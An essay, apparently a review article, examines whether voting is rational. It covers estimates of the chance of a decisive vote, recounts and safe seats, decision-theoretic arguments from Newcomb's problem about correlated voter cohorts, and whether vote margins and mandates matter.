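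One vote has also decided more recent elections. *One Vote, Huge Consequences* (Lucas, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 94 US elections decided by one vote between 2018 and 2025, almost a third of them for state legislatures. This total doesn't give a probability without the number of elections held, but it does rule out models in which a decisive vote should never happen anywhere.

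### Forecasts with two peaks

In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, Liron and Enoch (2023) accept most of Barnett's argument but doubt partial unimodality. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52%, but pollsters have trouble reaching one group of voters. She will get about 52% if they have corrected for this and about 48% if they haven't. A result of 48% may then be more likely than a tie. A last-minute terrorist attack could have the same effect if it moved 4% of the electorate to her rival, and so could a guru whose followers all vote as he tells them.

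Barnett suggested to them that his claim might still hold if restricted to races in which the possible error is about as large as the candidate's lead. Their fourth case is meant to refute this restricted version. The rival represents a minority that seldom votes, but whose members turn out in large numbers when they hear that the race is close. The error then occurs only when the lead is small, and it is large enough for the rival to win by a clear margin.

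How much this matters depends on how precisely one can predict the result within each scenario. If the forecasts of 52% and 48% are equally likely and each has a standard error of 2 points, the two bell curves merge into a single peak and the chance of a tie is about 12/n. With a standard error of 1 point, the peaks are separate and a tie is only about a quarter as likely as a result of 48%, but its probability is still about 5.4/n, above Barnett's bound of 5/n for an even race. The probability falls far below that bound, to about 0.03/n, when the standard error is half a point, but few pollsters could claim that accuracy even if they knew which scenario they were in.

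Liron and Enoch offer some evidence that forecasts can have two peaks. Polls in 2016 underrepresented white voters without college degrees, and studies of other elections have found late swings. They also cite Silver's 2014 Senate forecast, in which the Republicans were most likely to finish with 52 seats but more likely to get 49 or 50 than 51. But that forecast is about seats, which depend on many separate races, so it doesn't show that the vote share in any one state had two peaks.

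Liron and Enoch do not estimate how often partial unimodality fails, and they call for more empirical work. Barnett also replies that voters rarely know where the peaks are, so they have to average over the possibilities, which tends to fill in the valleys. Liron and Enoch answer that some voters know a good deal about their own district, and that uncertainty about the shape of a forecast may differ in kind from ordinary uncertainty about the result. They offer the second point only tentatively. If a voter can assign probabilities to the possible shapes, expected-value reasoning gives her no reason to leave them out.

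Ord's proof is harder to undermine in this way because it allows any number of peaks, as long as they are all on the same side of 50%. It can also cover some forecasts with a peak on each side. Suppose a voter expects a landslide but does not know for whom. If each of her two scenarios has a single peak and gives the underdog a 5% chance of winning, the bound is 1/(10n) in both, so it also holds overall.

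### Recounts and courts

In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) notes that people often think the possibility of a recount means no single vote can be decisive. A numerical example shows why a recount barely changes the value of a vote.

Suppose a candidate is certain to take office if she leads the first count by 1,000 votes, certain to lose if she trails by 1,000, and uncertain of the result in between. Her chance of taking office rises from zero to one over those 2,000 steps, so a vote in that range adds 1/2,000 on average, far less than a vote that settles the result outright. But if all the counts in the range are about equally likely, the election is 2,000 times as likely to fall somewhere in the range as on any one count. The two factors cancel, so a vote is worth the same as it would be if a single vote could settle the result.

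Control of the Virginia House of Delegates once depended on a single tied race, as the Center for American Progress describes in *The Power of One Vote*. After the 2017 election, a recount put the Democratic candidate one vote ahead. A court then counted a disputed ballot for the Republican, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each. Officials broke the tie by drawing a name from a bowl. The Republican won, and his party kept its majority. With one more valid vote, the Democrat would have won the seat and ended that majority.

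A commenter on Gelman's post raised a different problem. If an intelligence officer learned that foreign agents had taken control of the voting machines, the officer's own vote would have no chance of being decisive, however close the polls were. The commenter is right, because the bounds assume that the votes determine the winner. A voter who suspects fraud can multiply the value of her vote by the chance of an honest count, so a 5% chance of a rigged count reduces the value by 5%.

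### Safe seats and elections in two stages

Many voters elect a representative, or a slate of presidential electors, who then takes part in a second vote. Ord therefore applies his bound twice, once for each vote. If a constituency has n₁ voters and its underdog has a 25% chance of winning, the chance of a local tie is at least 1/(2n₁). If there are n₂ constituencies, and the national underdog would have a 10% chance of winning given a tie in this one, the chance that the constituency decides the national result is at least 1/(5n₂). Multiplying these bounds gives 1/(10 × n₁ × n₂), or about one-tenth of 1/n, where n is the number of voters in the country.

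The second probability has to assume a local tie, because close states and close national elections tend to occur together. Good Morning America's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state* reports that a single state was decisive in only about 1 in 8 scenarios in the polling site 538's forecast. In Silver's model, Donald Trump had a 9% chance of winning by fewer electoral votes than Pennsylvania's 19. Neyman estimates that this chance rose to 25–30% if Trump won Pennsylvania by less than a point. The same correlation lowers the value of a vote in a safe state such as California.

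Safe seats therefore remain an exception, as both Ord and Gelman accept. Gelman notes that 15 to 20 million Californians would vote in 2024 and that the chance of a tie in the state was far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's proof, which gives a bound of 1/n only when the two candidates are equally likely to win. But even when the national average is favorable, a few voters can have excellent odds while many have hardly any. Ord warns against treating his formula as a general moral case for voting, at least in countries without proportional representation. A voter in a safe state may still have a reason to vote if the same ballot includes a close local race or referendum.

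### Not knowing which candidate is better

If a vote for the better candidate does $467 of good, a vote for the worse one does the same amount of harm. Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman make this point in "Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism" (2023). Some members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good, recommend voting in swing states.

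A voter can include her doubts in the calculation. If q is the chance that she has picked the better candidate, and the gap between the candidates is the same size whichever one is better, the expected value of her vote is multiplied by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. At 60% confidence, the $467 falls to $93. At 51%, it falls to about $9, which is less than the cost of the trip, and below 50% she should stay home or vote for the other candidate.

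She should probably be less confident than she feels, since millions of people with access to the same information are just as sure of the opposite. Some of this disagreement reflects different values, but where people disagree about which policies work, many voters on one side or the other must be wrong. In a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), Brennan also complained that effective altruists often simply assign a value to the difference between two parties, though they would insist on careful measurement before choosing a charity.

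Barnett's figure of $500 per citizen is open to that complaint, because he stipulates the 5% gain in efficiency. But the figure could be much too high without affecting his conclusion, since with a voting cost of $10, the stakes condition requires only $20 per citizen, or 0.2% of federal tax revenue. Whether a voter can identify the candidate who would deliver that gain is a separate question. Barnett distinguishes what is rational given voters' actual beliefs from what is rational given the beliefs they ought to have, and he defends voting only in the second sense, so his conclusion is compatible with the view that many voters are too ignorant or biased to do any good by voting.

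Becoming well informed adds to the cost of voting. In *Why It's OK to Ignore Politics* (2020), in a passage that Econlib's *Freiman* quotes, Freiman compares voting to the SAT, the American college admission test, which takes only a few hours but requires years of study to do well on. For someone who has not followed politics, that study may raise c from $10 to thousands of dollars. Someone who follows politics out of interest or for work has already done the study, so only the trip to the polls counts toward c.

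### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some people accept the arithmetic but still think it unreasonable to act on a chance of 1 in 100 million. Barnett admits he sometimes feels this way. Expected-value reasoning also has known problems with extremely small probabilities. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a stranger exploits this reasoning by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over a wallet.

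Barnett's reply draws on Parfit, who asked what would happen if nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 1,000 such components in each of 100 reactors, the engineers would be ignoring 100,000 of these risks every day, and a catastrophe would occur every ten days on average. Parfit concluded that no chance is too small to consider when the stakes are high enough.

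The comparison with voting is imperfect because the engineers' risks are independent and soon add up to near certainty, while the chances of voters in the same election are linked. If the result is a one-vote win, every vote for the winner was decisive, and in a landslide none was. A million voters with a one-in-a-million chance each therefore do not make it likely that anyone will be decisive. The chances add up only over many elections, which could take centuries for large ones.

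But the example does count against a fixed threshold below which any chance may be ignored. If the threshold were high enough for people to dismiss voting in most national elections, the engineers could also dismiss risks that they clearly should guard against. And there is no evidence for the mugger's promise, whereas the odds of a decisive vote come from forecasts and past elections. Barnett adds that even someone who ignores tiny chances should admit that voting often has a positive expected value, which skeptics had denied.

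### Better uses of the hour

Barnett compares voting only with abstaining. He notes that, strictly speaking, an act is rational only if it is better than every alternative, and that someone who wants to do good might instead spend the hour earning money for charity.

Freiman makes a general argument of this kind in *A Quick Argument Against Voting*. It would be bad if nobody filled cavities, but that doesn't oblige any particular person to become a dentist. Likewise, he argues, a world in which some people cast informed votes while others earn money for effective charities is better than one in which everybody votes. In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), he has since defended effective altruism's emphasis on individual action against critics who say the movement neglects political institutions.

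In a comment on Ord's essay, Vasco Grilo estimated what size of donation would do as much good as one vote. He started with a very generous $120,000 of benefit to Americans per voter. He divided this by 100 to convert it into donations to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, then by 10 for the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and then by 30 for a fund that makes grants to benefit the long-term future. By this estimate, a vote is equivalent to a $4 donation to the fund, which someone paid $20 an hour earns in 12 minutes.

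Ord replied that conversions this extreme are unreliable. They imply that $1 given to the fund does as much good as $30,000 spread across Americans, but if 0.1% of that $30,000 went to something extremely valuable, that share alone could do more good than the dollar. He also thinks people trying to do good should normally do what others regard as a basic responsibility, partly because common sense may reflect something the calculation leaves out.

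However, Grilo's first step is enough to cast doubt on whether a typical vote is worth the time. If a dollar sent to a poor household does 100 times as much good as a dollar given to the average American, donating an hour's pay of $20 does $2,000 worth of good, more than four times the vote's $467. Voting would then do more good only in a closer race or one with higher stakes, such as a presidential election in a swing state.

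The comparison is different if the donation goes to a campaign. Neyman's best guess is that a campaign can gain an extra swing-state vote for about $1,000. Someone who earns $50 in the hour it takes to vote could donate that money and gain the campaign about a twentieth of a vote, which at the 2024 odds has about a 1 in 120 million chance of changing who becomes president. For someone who lives in a swing state, voting is 20 times as effective as donating. A Californian with the 1 in a billion chance estimated for 2008 would do about eight times as much by donating.

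All these comparisons assume that the person who skips voting will work the extra hour and give the money away. A reader of Freiman's argument doubted that many nonvoters do. If someone on a fixed salary would otherwise spend the hour watching television, the charity gets nothing whether or not they vote.

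## The case for counting people who decide alike

When someone plans to skip an election because her one vote won't matter, people often answer, "What if everyone thought like that?" A causal decision theorist can reply that her staying home won't make anyone else stay home. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the question more weight. Other people face the same facts and reason in much the same way, so if her reasoning leads her to stay home, theirs probably will too, and thousands of absent voters can change a result. On this view, her cohort is the people whose decision to vote is correlated with hers, and she should compare what happens if the whole cohort votes with what happens if it stays home.

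Two rivals to causal decision theory support this comparison, for different reasons. In evidential decision theory, her vote counts for more than one vote because it is evidence that similar people are voting. In logical decision theory, she is choosing the output of a decision procedure she shares with other people. Both theories owe much to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two.

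### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969. A player sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A being has already predicted her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. She has watched it make hundreds of these predictions, all correct.

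A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because her choice can't change whether the million is there, and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* sums up this theory in a slogan: ["Choose the action with the best news value"](#). The formal version adds up the value V of every way the world might turn out, W, weighted by how probable W is given that she performs the act A:

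value of A = Σ V(W) × P(W | A)

Causal decision theory replaces P(W | A) with the probability that W would come about if the agent did A. The two probabilities differ when an act is correlated with something it doesn't influence, as the player's choice is with the prediction. If the being is right 99% of the time, the evidential value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Evidentialists point out that people who take one box leave richer, an argument known as "why ain'cha rich?". The philosopher David Lewis replied that people who take both boxes had worse opportunities. The opaque box was empty by the time they chose, so taking the $1,000 was the best they could do.

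### From two boxes to two prisoners

Nobody has met a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, but Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to inform on the other or stay silent. Lewis used money instead of jail terms to make the similarity clear. The table gives one prisoner's payoff.

| Her choice | The other stays silent | The other informs |
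|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Inform | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Informing adds $1,000 no matter what the other prisoner does, just as taking the transparent box adds $1,000 no matter what the being predicted. Two causal decision theorists therefore inform on each other and get $1,000 each, although they would have gotten $1 million each if both had stayed silent.

The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the being's prediction. If the two prisoners think alike, one's silence is evidence that the other is silent too. If c is the chance that they make the same choice, silence has an expected value of 1,000,000c and informing has an expected value of 1,000c + 1,001,000(1 − c). On the evidential view, silence is therefore better whenever c is above 0.5005, which is only slightly more than an even chance.

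The disagreement depends on the prisoners being selfish, as the philosopher Sam Fullhart notes in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*. A prisoner who cared about the other as much as herself would stay silent even on the causal view, because her silence costs her $1,000 and gives the other prisoner $1 million. Something similar is true of voters.

### The evidential case for voting

The political scientist Robert Grafstein applied evidential decision theory to turnout in a 1991 article. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, from an archive of political science graduate students' notes, describes his analogy of a person who wants to intercept a colleague on the way to work. If the two have nearly the same tastes, she can choose where to wait by asking which route she would take herself. Similarly, a member of a political group can treat her own decision to vote as a sign of what the group will do,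 and the group is large enough to affect the result. Grafstein's formal model also has equilibria that match turnout in real elections.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed made a short argument of this kind in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), treating a large election as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that a better comparison is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. In this version, the opaque box contains the million if a certain quantity is above one half, just as a referendum passes if more than half the votes are yes, and the million does not depend on a prediction about the particular player. If voters care only about themselves, evidential decision theory then favors taking one box and voting, while causal decision theory favors taking both boxes and staying home.

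Fullhart gives the fullest version of this argument. In his example, Daisy is a much better candidate than Donald, and the voter lives in New Jersey, where Daisy is forecast to get 56% to 64% of the vote and has well over a 99% chance of winning. These are *The Economist*'s 2020 figures for Joe Biden. The voter's own ballot will almost certainly make no difference. But whatever draws her to the polls probably also affects people like her in swing states, since Americans with similar backgrounds tend to vote alike. Daisy may therefore be noticeably more likely to become president given that this voter turns out than given that she stays home.

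Fullhart also cites evidence that people can learn something about others from their own choices. Psychologists have long found that people who behave in a certain way think the behavior is more common than other people do. Some of this is surely bias, but people's estimates of how common a response is tend to become more accurate when researchers first ask them how they would respond, which suggests that their own response carries information about others.

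### The logical case

Evidential decision theory values a voter's choice as evidence about what others will do. A logical decision theorist starts instead from the idea that two calculators given the same sum will show the same answer, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if several people decide by the same reasoning, anyone who works out what that reasoning recommends is working it out for all of them. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a voter should therefore vote if she belongs to a correlated cohort with similar goals and the cohort's chance of swinging the election is worth more than its members' combined costs of voting.

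Two people never reason in exactly the same way, so the theory also has to deal with partial similarity. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, a voter who imagines changing her decision also imagines others changing theirs, with a higher probability the more they resemble her.

Gary Drescher made a related case in *Good and Real* (2006), before most of the work on logical decision theory. He argued that the chance of breaking a tie can't justify voting in a very large election, even for a voter who cares about everyone, because that chance falls faster than the electorate grows. Like Brennan's tiny figure, this conclusion assumes that the expected vote share is known. Drescher's argument against the causal calculation is therefore much stronger for selfish voters than for the altruists he had in mind.

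### What earlier turnout reveals

Some logical decision theorists expect the evidential argument to give a vote much less weight than their own argument does. By election day, a voter has seen how many people like her voted last time, and has perhaps heard a friend say he has just voted, so her own decision adds little evidence about whether people like her will vote.

They compare her to the player in a variant called the Transparent Newcomb problem, where both boxes are transparent. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains, the player no longer learns anything about the million from her choice, because she can see whether it is there. Evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, therefore recommends taking both boxes. Drescher would still take only one.

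Past turnout is a less complete view of the box, since the voter still doesn't know how many people will vote this time. How much her own decision adds depends on how uncertain she is. Let t be the turnout she expects in a group of people like her, and let s be the standard error of that forecast. If she knows nothing about herself that sets her apart from the rest of the group, her voting rather than abstaining raises the turnout she should expect from the others by

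s² ÷ [t × (1 − t)]

The table applies this to a group of 10 million people.

| What she knows about the group's turnout | Rise in expected turnout if she votes | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any rate is equally likely) | 33 percentage points | 3.3 million |
| 60%, give or take 10 points | 4.2 points | 417,000 |
| 60%, give or take 3 points | 0.38 points | 37,500 |
| 60%, give or take 1 point | 0.04 points | 4,200 |

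A good forecast removes nearly all of the effect, as the logical theorists expect, but the remainder is still thousands of votes. Fullhart adds that further evidence can sometimes strengthen the correlation. For example, a poll might show that other people are weighing the same considerations as the voter.

The assumption that she knows nothing special about herself is harder to defend. Suppose she already feels eager to vote before she goes to the polls. She can infer from that feeling what similar people are likely to do, and actually voting gives her almost no further evidence. Philosophers writing on Newcomb's problem call this the tickle defense, and use it to argue that even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes.

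Wikisum raises a similar objection to Grafstein's argument. The analogy with the colleague works only if both people take the route they like best. If one of them deliberately takes a different route, she has no reason to think the other will switch too. Likewise, a person who would rather stay home, and who votes only because it would be good news, learns little from her vote about people who would also rather stay home and have never heard of this argument. Grafstein seems to concede much of the objection when he writes that acting out of character "cannot be the agent's expected, rational behavior".

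The logical version avoids the problem with forecasts. A forecast of 60% is accurate partly because people who reason as she does usually vote, so if that reasoning favored staying home, the forecast would have been lower. She therefore can't treat the forecast as fixed and conclude that her decision doesn't matter. But this helps only if many people actually reason as she does.

### How large the cohort has to be

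For a self-interested voter, a cohort multiplies the benefit of voting but not her own cost. Let k be her net cohort, the number of extra votes her candidate gains on balance if she votes rather than abstains, including her own. Let p be the chance that one vote changes the winner, B her personal gain from a win and c her cost of voting. As long as each extra vote adds about the same chance of winning, she should vote if

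k × p × B > c

In one of the closest states, the voter with the $1,000 tax cut had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 election, so one vote was worth a hundredth of a cent to her. If voting cost her $10, she needed a net cohort of more than 100,000 to justify it. That assumes the rest of the cohort also voted where the race was closest. If its members lived all over the country, the average chance of 1 in 60 million is more appropriate, and the cohort had to exceed 600,000.

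Arbital's rule counts the whole cohort's costs, but it leads to the same condition, k × p × B > c, for selfish voters who all want the same result. Each of the k members gains k × p × B and has a cost of c, so summing over the cohort multiplies both sides by k.

On the evidential view, 600,000 is a lot. With a turnout forecast of 60%, give or take 3 points, her group would need 160 million members, more than voted in 2008. If she stood to gain $10,000 instead, 16 million members would be enough. Under evidential decision theory, voting can therefore be worthwhile for selfish people, but only if the personal stakes are high or turnout is hard to predict.

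A public-spirited voter is in a different position because she also cares about the other members' time. If k people vote, the public can expect k times the benefit and also bears k times the cost:

k × p × B > k × c

Here B is the benefit to everyone. k cancels out, which leaves the ordinary pivotal-vote calculation. A commenter on *A Rationalist Argument for Voting* concludes that for voters with a shared altruistic aim, "to first order, correlation is irrelevant".

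This weakens Fullhart's claim that even where causal decision theory already favors voting, the evidential case is stronger because it adds the value of the correlated votes. The consequentialism he defends can count everyone's interests equally, and evidence that 1,000 other people are voting is also evidence that they are giving up part of their day. Including them increases both the total benefits and the total costs, but doesn't change which is greater.

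Mixing the two kinds of voter leads to mistakes. Another commenter imagines a million sensible people who each gain 1,000 units if party A wins and lose 1 unit by voting. A rival party of cranks is equally likely to get any number of votes from zero to a million. One more vote for A then raises each person's expected gain by 0.001 units, which is less than the 1 unit the voter loses. But if all of them stay home, each loses about 1,000 units to save 1. In reply, someone points out that people who say a win is worth 1,000 to them often mean that it would be good for the country. Adding up a million such figures would count the same public benefit a million times.

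### When it matters to a public-spirited voter

The k cancels only if every vote adds the same amount to the chance of winning. Over a large enough range of votes, a candidate's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly when she is far behind, quickly when the race is close, and slowly again when she is far ahead.

In a competitive race, the curve makes little practical difference. In the state with a million other voters, the better candidate has a 20% chance of winning, her victory is worth $100 million, and one vote is worth $467. If 10,000 extra supporters vote together, each vote is worth $499 on average. With 100,000, the average rises to $595. With 200,000, it falls to $397 because many of the votes are no longer needed, but all these figures are far above $10.

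A safe seat is different. Suppose that in the district with 100,000 other voters, the better candidate is forecast to win 65% of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points. Suppose also that her victory is again worth $100 million, and that some of the supporters counted in the forecast stay home together.

| Supporters who stay home | Chance that she loses | Expected loss per absent supporter |
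|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.5 cents |
| 5,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 30 cents |
| 12,000 | 1 in 740 | $11 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 21 | $239 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 2 | $1,667 |

In a safe seat, one supporter acting alone can save herself a $10 trip to the polls at almost no risk to the result, but if a cohort of 12,000 stays home, the seat is no longer safe. "What if everyone thought like that?" is therefore a better question in a safe seat than in a close one, where a public-spirited voter already has enough reason to vote. The table covers only the cases where everyone in the cohort votes or nobody does, and the cohort might do better still by sending only some of its members.

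Correlation can also matter when votes within the cohort have different values, as in Fullhart's example. Suppose electing the better president is worth $3.3 billion. A vote in a very safe state, with a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the election, is worth $3.30. The average American vote in 2024, with a 1 in 28 million chance, would be worth about $118. A safe-state voter who sees herself as choosing for a nationwide cohort can assign her vote the average value and should therefore vote, even though her own ballot alone wouldn't justify the trip to the polls.

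But the cohort could do better by voting only where the race is close. And if a voter stays home because her state is safe, her choice is little evidence of what people in Pennsylvania will do, since they don't have that reason. Fullhart's argument works best for a voter who decides for reasons that apply equally in both states, such as how much she likes Daisy.

### Opponents who decide alike

The same factors may bring both sides to the polls. Fullhart's example is a plan for more redistributive taxes, which attracts some voters and alarms others. If a voter's turnout is evidence of as many extra votes for Donald as for Daisy, the voter's net cohort is just her own vote, and a selfish evidential decision theorist has no more reason to vote than a causal one.

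Fullhart finds it hard to imagine that the two sides would match exactly. That is fair, but the selfish voter needs a net gain of hundreds of thousands of votes. Suppose there are 10 million people on her side and 9 million on the other, and her turnout is equally good evidence about both groups. With the 3-point forecast error, her side gains 37,500 votes and the other gains 33,750, for a net gain of only 3,750.

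The public-spirited voter may lose more, because voters on both sides pay the cost. In the simplest case, two neighbors support opposing candidates and use the same reasoning to decide whether to vote. If both vote, their ballots cancel out at a total cost of $20, so by the logical theory they should both stay home. In a larger cohort with members on both sides, each member's vote is worth its usual value multiplied by the cohort's net share for the better candidate. If the usual value is $467 and the cohort splits 51 to 49, the net share is 2% and a vote is worth about $9, just under the $10 cost of casting it. At 55 to 45, it is worth about $47.

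Correlation can also turn a good reason to vote into a reason to abstain when a voter's decision is correlated with those of more people on the rival's side than on her own. Fullhart describes a member of a minority group whose decision to stay home is evidence that some of her group will stay home, and that even more of the rival's supporters will. According to evidential decision theory, she should then stay home.

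Fullhart also gives a stranger case, in which an undecided voter chooses almost at random and finds that she always backs the loser. If the pattern is real, her vote for Donald is evidence that Daisy will win, so an evidential decision theorist in her place who wanted Daisy to win should vote for Donald. Fullhart accepts this but argues that it can't apply to most people. If one person in a group of ten always differs from the other nine, each of those nine still agrees with eight others.

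Weak negative correlations can be more widespread than his example suggests. If Daisy always gets exactly five of the ten votes, whoever casts them, then each vote for her is slight evidence against every other vote for her. But the other nine people cast only one fewer vote for her if the tenth supports her instead of Donald, which exactly cancels the tenth person's own vote. On average across a whole electorate, negative correlation can't do more than cancel a person's own vote.

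### Who belongs to the cohort

A logical decision theorist has to know how many people share her reasoning, and no one has a reliable way to find out. The theory's supporters have not agreed on how to define the logical consequences of a choice when many people use similar but not identical methods. Depending on how strict the definition is, a voter's group might include only herself or half the electorate.

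A voter makes two decisions, which complicates the count. People in every party may share her reasons for voting or staying home, but only some of them may accept her reasons for choosing a candidate. Counting only the people who share both sets of reasons makes the cohort smaller but more united. Voting also takes more effort for some people than for others, so someone who lives next door to a polling place and someone who would have to take two buses may reason alike and still decide differently about whether to vote.

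Hardly anyone has heard of logical decision theory, either. If her cohort contains only people who vote because of the theory, it is far too small to matter. On a more generous reading, the theory only removes an objection to a common reason for voting. Many people already vote because they think it would be bad if everyone like them stayed home. Someone who abandoned that reasoning after learning the causal calculation can return to it and rejoin them.

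Membership in the logical cohort would then depend on sharing the common-sense thought rather than the theory behind it. But many people vote from habit or loyalty and would do so whatever that thought recommended. They may resemble a voter who reasons this way in age, income and party, but they don't belong to her logical cohort because their decisions don't come from the same reasoning. Demographic correlations of the kind Fullhart cites can support the evidential argument, but they can't measure a logical cohort.

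### The voter's illusion

Ordinary people do seem to reason this way. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 315 undergraduates about an imaginary election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, each student was to imagine supporting Party A in a country where each of the two parties had 4 million supporters and another 4 million people were independents.

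Some students read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. One student's vote had the same causal effect in both versions. But a student could see her own turnout as a sign that Party A would win only in the second version, where the result depended on whether people like her voted. Students who read that version were more likely to say they would vote and to think that their decision would affect other supporters.

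The psychologists called this the voter's illusion. The name fits students who believed that their voting would cause others to vote, which is false on every theory discussed here. But it also assumes that students who only took their own turnout as a good sign were mistaken, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about that. The experiment also measured what students said about an invented election, and Wikisum doubts that people would behave the same way in a real one.

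### Good news as a reason to act

A second experiment in the same study illustrates the causal objection. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had been told that people with long life expectancies tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others had been told the reverse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy. Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't lengthen anyone's life, so students who deliberately kept theirs in longer got discomfort and a misleading sign of good health.

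To a causal decision theorist, voting in order to learn that others are voting is the same mistake. On election day, either enough like-minded people will go to the polls or they won't. If they will, a selfish voter can stay home, keep her $10 and still get her tax cut. If they won't, her trip is wasted. The correlation between her choice and theirs does not make voting the better option in either case, just as the being's skill at prediction does not change what is in the box.

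Logical decision theorists can agree about the cold water, because the condition of a person's heart does not depend on how she reasons about keeping her arm in it. Her choice therefore does not determine that condition, even in the logical sense. Other voters' decisions do depend on reasoning, and some of that reasoning may be the same as hers. Accepting the logical argument therefore does not commit anyone to acting for the sake of good news in general, but it still implies that she should take the trouble to vote for the sake of votes that her own trip to the polls does not cause.

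Evidentialists answer with a voting version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. A group of selfish people who all reason causally will stay home and may lose something that each of them valued far more than avoiding the trip to the polls. Fullhart quotes the philosopher Julia Nefsky's similar complaint that when enough people reason this way, "serious avoidable harm results". A causal theorist can grant that the group would have done better if all its members had voted, and even that each should have paid beforehand for an arrangement that got everyone to the polls. She denies only that any one of them could have improved matters by voting without such an arrangement or any influence over the others.

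## The case that the size of a win matters

In the pivotal-vote calculation, and in most arguments about cohorts, a win by one vote is as good as a win by a million. Some critics object that a bigger win changes what the winner does in office. Others argue that every vote for the winner helps cause the win, even when there are votes to spare. Both views differ from the argument for extra votes as a safety margin, which is only about making the win more certain.

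If either view is right, people have a reason to vote in the many races that nobody expects to be close. Clemence Tricaud and Romain Wacziarg studied more than 35,000 House, Senate and presidential elections since the Civil War and found that double-digit margins have been the norm in states and congressional districts since 1952, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

### Mandates

Candidates who win by large majorities often claim a mandate, meaning that voters have authorized them to carry out their program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the mandate theory as the view that how much a candidate can get done in office depends partly on the size of her lead.

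Guerrero (2010) argues in *The paradox of voting and the ethics of political representation* that a representative's mandate matters morally. The more support she has, the more she may act as a trustee, who does what she thinks is best, rather than as a delegate, who does what her constituents currently prefer. Guerrero measures support by the percentage of all adults in the jurisdiction who voted for her. If 30,000 of a district's 100,000 adults did so, she has 30% support, and one more vote would make it 30.001%.

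Guerrero thinks people should want a candidate they support to be a trustee. A representative has staff, time and confidential information that voters lack, can decide faster than they can, and can compromise on one bill to save another. Each vote adds slightly to her mandate, so it does some good even in a landslide.

Arvan (2017), in *The Rationality of Voting and Duties of Elected Officials*, accepts much of this but points out that people often support a candidate while disliking part of her platform. For example, a voter might like a candidate's economic policy but not her plan to preserve butterflies. He would want her to act as a delegate on butterflies and follow his preferences. Arvan concludes that mandates give a party's base a reason to vote but often don't give swing voters one. He also argues that well-run polls measure support better than the last election does, because people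 change their minds. If representatives relied on polls, an extra vote would add little to a mandate.

### The marginal voter's curse

Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014), in *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, model an election in which policy depends on both who wins and by how much. Policy can be anywhere from 0, the worse party's position, to 1, the better party's. If s is the better party's share of the vote, then

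policy = w × s + (1 − w) × (1 if the better party wins, 0 if it loses)

Here w is the weight on the vote share. At w = 0, only winning matters. At w = 1, policy is a compromise in proportion to the votes, as it might be if the parties had to bargain. In between, policy jumps when a party passes 50%, but every vote that doesn't decide the winner also moves it a little.

If policy depends on each party's share of the vote, poorly informed people have a reason to abstain, even if voting takes no time, money or effort. Suppose the better party has three of five votes, or 60%. A sixth vote for it would raise its share to 67%, while a sixth vote for the other party would lower it to 50%. Someone who picks a party at random is as likely to take away 10 points as to add 7, so on average she makes policy worse. This effect, called the marginal voter's curse, arises because the better party tends to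 be ahead if the other voters know anything at all, and a vote for the party that is ahead moves the shares less than a vote for the party that is behind.

To do more good than harm in this example, she needs at least a 60% chance of picking the better party. The better party also received 60% of the existing votes, so she should vote only if she is a better judge than the average voter. But if everyone below the average stays home, the average rises and more people drop out. When only the vote share matters and there are no committed partisans, almost everyone in a large electorate abstains except a few experts. When there are partisans, fewer independents abstain because their votes are needed to outvote the partisans.

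The curse depends on policy following a party's lead as a share of the votes cast. If policy instead followed the lead as a share of everyone eligible to vote, a vote for either party would move policy equally far and the curse would disappear. Herrera and colleagues leave open which rule is closer to real elections.

### Do politicians respond to margins?

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Senate. *Dynamic Responsiveness In the US Senate* (Fowler 2004) compared the ideology of candidates from 1936 to 2000 with that of their party's previous candidate in the same state. Fowler measured ideology from roll-call votes, so he could include only candidates who had served in Congress.

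In 424 cases, the state's previous Senate election had been two years earlier. The larger the Republican share of the vote in that election, the further both parties' next candidates moved to the right. An average-sized increase in the Republican share predicted a shift 28% as large as the average change in ideology, give or take 17 percentage points. The figure rose to 45% when Fowler accounted for southern Democrats and northeastern Republicans. When he also accounted for which party had won, vote share still mattered, but the win itself had no significant effect.

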